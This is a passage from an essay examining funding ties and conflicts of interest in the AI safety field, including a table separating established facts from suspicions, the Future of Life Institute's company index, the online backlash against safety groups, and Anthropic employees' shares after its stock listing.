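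*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, following scholars who trace the movement's intellectual roots to eugenics and objecting that companies wrote their safety frameworks without consulting the communities AI affects. The movement's roots are weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since people can reach a true conclusion from a bad tradition. The complaint about consultation is much stronger, because somebody has to decide how great a risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and so far a few companies have decided for everyone.

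*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a related division between researchers who study catastrophic risks and those who study AI's effects on people today, which may help explain the choice of targets. People concerned mainly with superintelligence will watch the company with the best model, while those concerned with children or surveillance have reason to watch companies with many users or military customers. The November lawsuit is a rare case in which campaigners with both concerns chose the same defendants.

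These studies make it plausible that a grant or a friendship can change what someone concludes about a particular company, which is a good reason to ask for disclosure. They don't prove bias, because none of them measures whether this happened.

#### What people know and what they suspect

| Tie | Established fact | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI | The funder's advisers included two OpenAI researchers who lived with its director | Friendship, rather than the published reasons, decided the grant |
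| Tallinn, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded the institute and led Anthropic's first funding round | The institute favours Anthropic |
| Anthropic's employees and their shares | The listing made many of them very rich | They resist slowing down because it would cost them money |
| AI companies' investors and political funds | Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund Leading the Future | Industry organised the online attacks on safety groups |

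The case for suspecting the Future of Life Institute of favoritism in grading companies is weak. Its index ranks Anthropic first, but the institute's director has publicly demanded that Anthropic stop its work on self-improvement. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, yet his company recently failed the index, which suggests that donations don't buy good grades.

The online attacks began after Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Commentators accused safety groups of running a paid campaign, and some said its aim was to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts and found that much of the backlash came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political funds or the White House. He also found that some of the most active critics had no known link to industry. Johnston leads an AI watchdog group, so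 he has a side too, and his evidence shows who repeated the accusations but can't show that anyone coordinated them. The public break with Anthropic also counts against the claim that the campaign was meant to help the company, since people secretly working for it would be unlikely to protest outside its offices or urge its staff to resign.

Employees' shares are a more serious concern, and the listing has added to it. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected many employees to become millionaires and some to become billionaires. Shultz, who dislikes effective altruism, points out that many employees belong to the movement or sympathise with it. Some will probably give money to AI safety groups. Anthropic's gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund would be worth another $50 billion at a $1 trillion valuation.

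Even a small part of that could transform a field in which $30 million was once an unusually large grant. It could pay for research, evaluators and campaigns that no company would fund directly. But a nonprofit that depends on Anthropic's shares, or on donors who still own them, would lose money if Anthropic stopped training better models, so it might find reasons to press other companies instead. Donors could reduce this conflict by selling their shares before they give, and by promising several years of funding that doesn't depend on what the nonprofit says about Anthropic. Evaluators could refuse the money, which would be easiest for those with government support.
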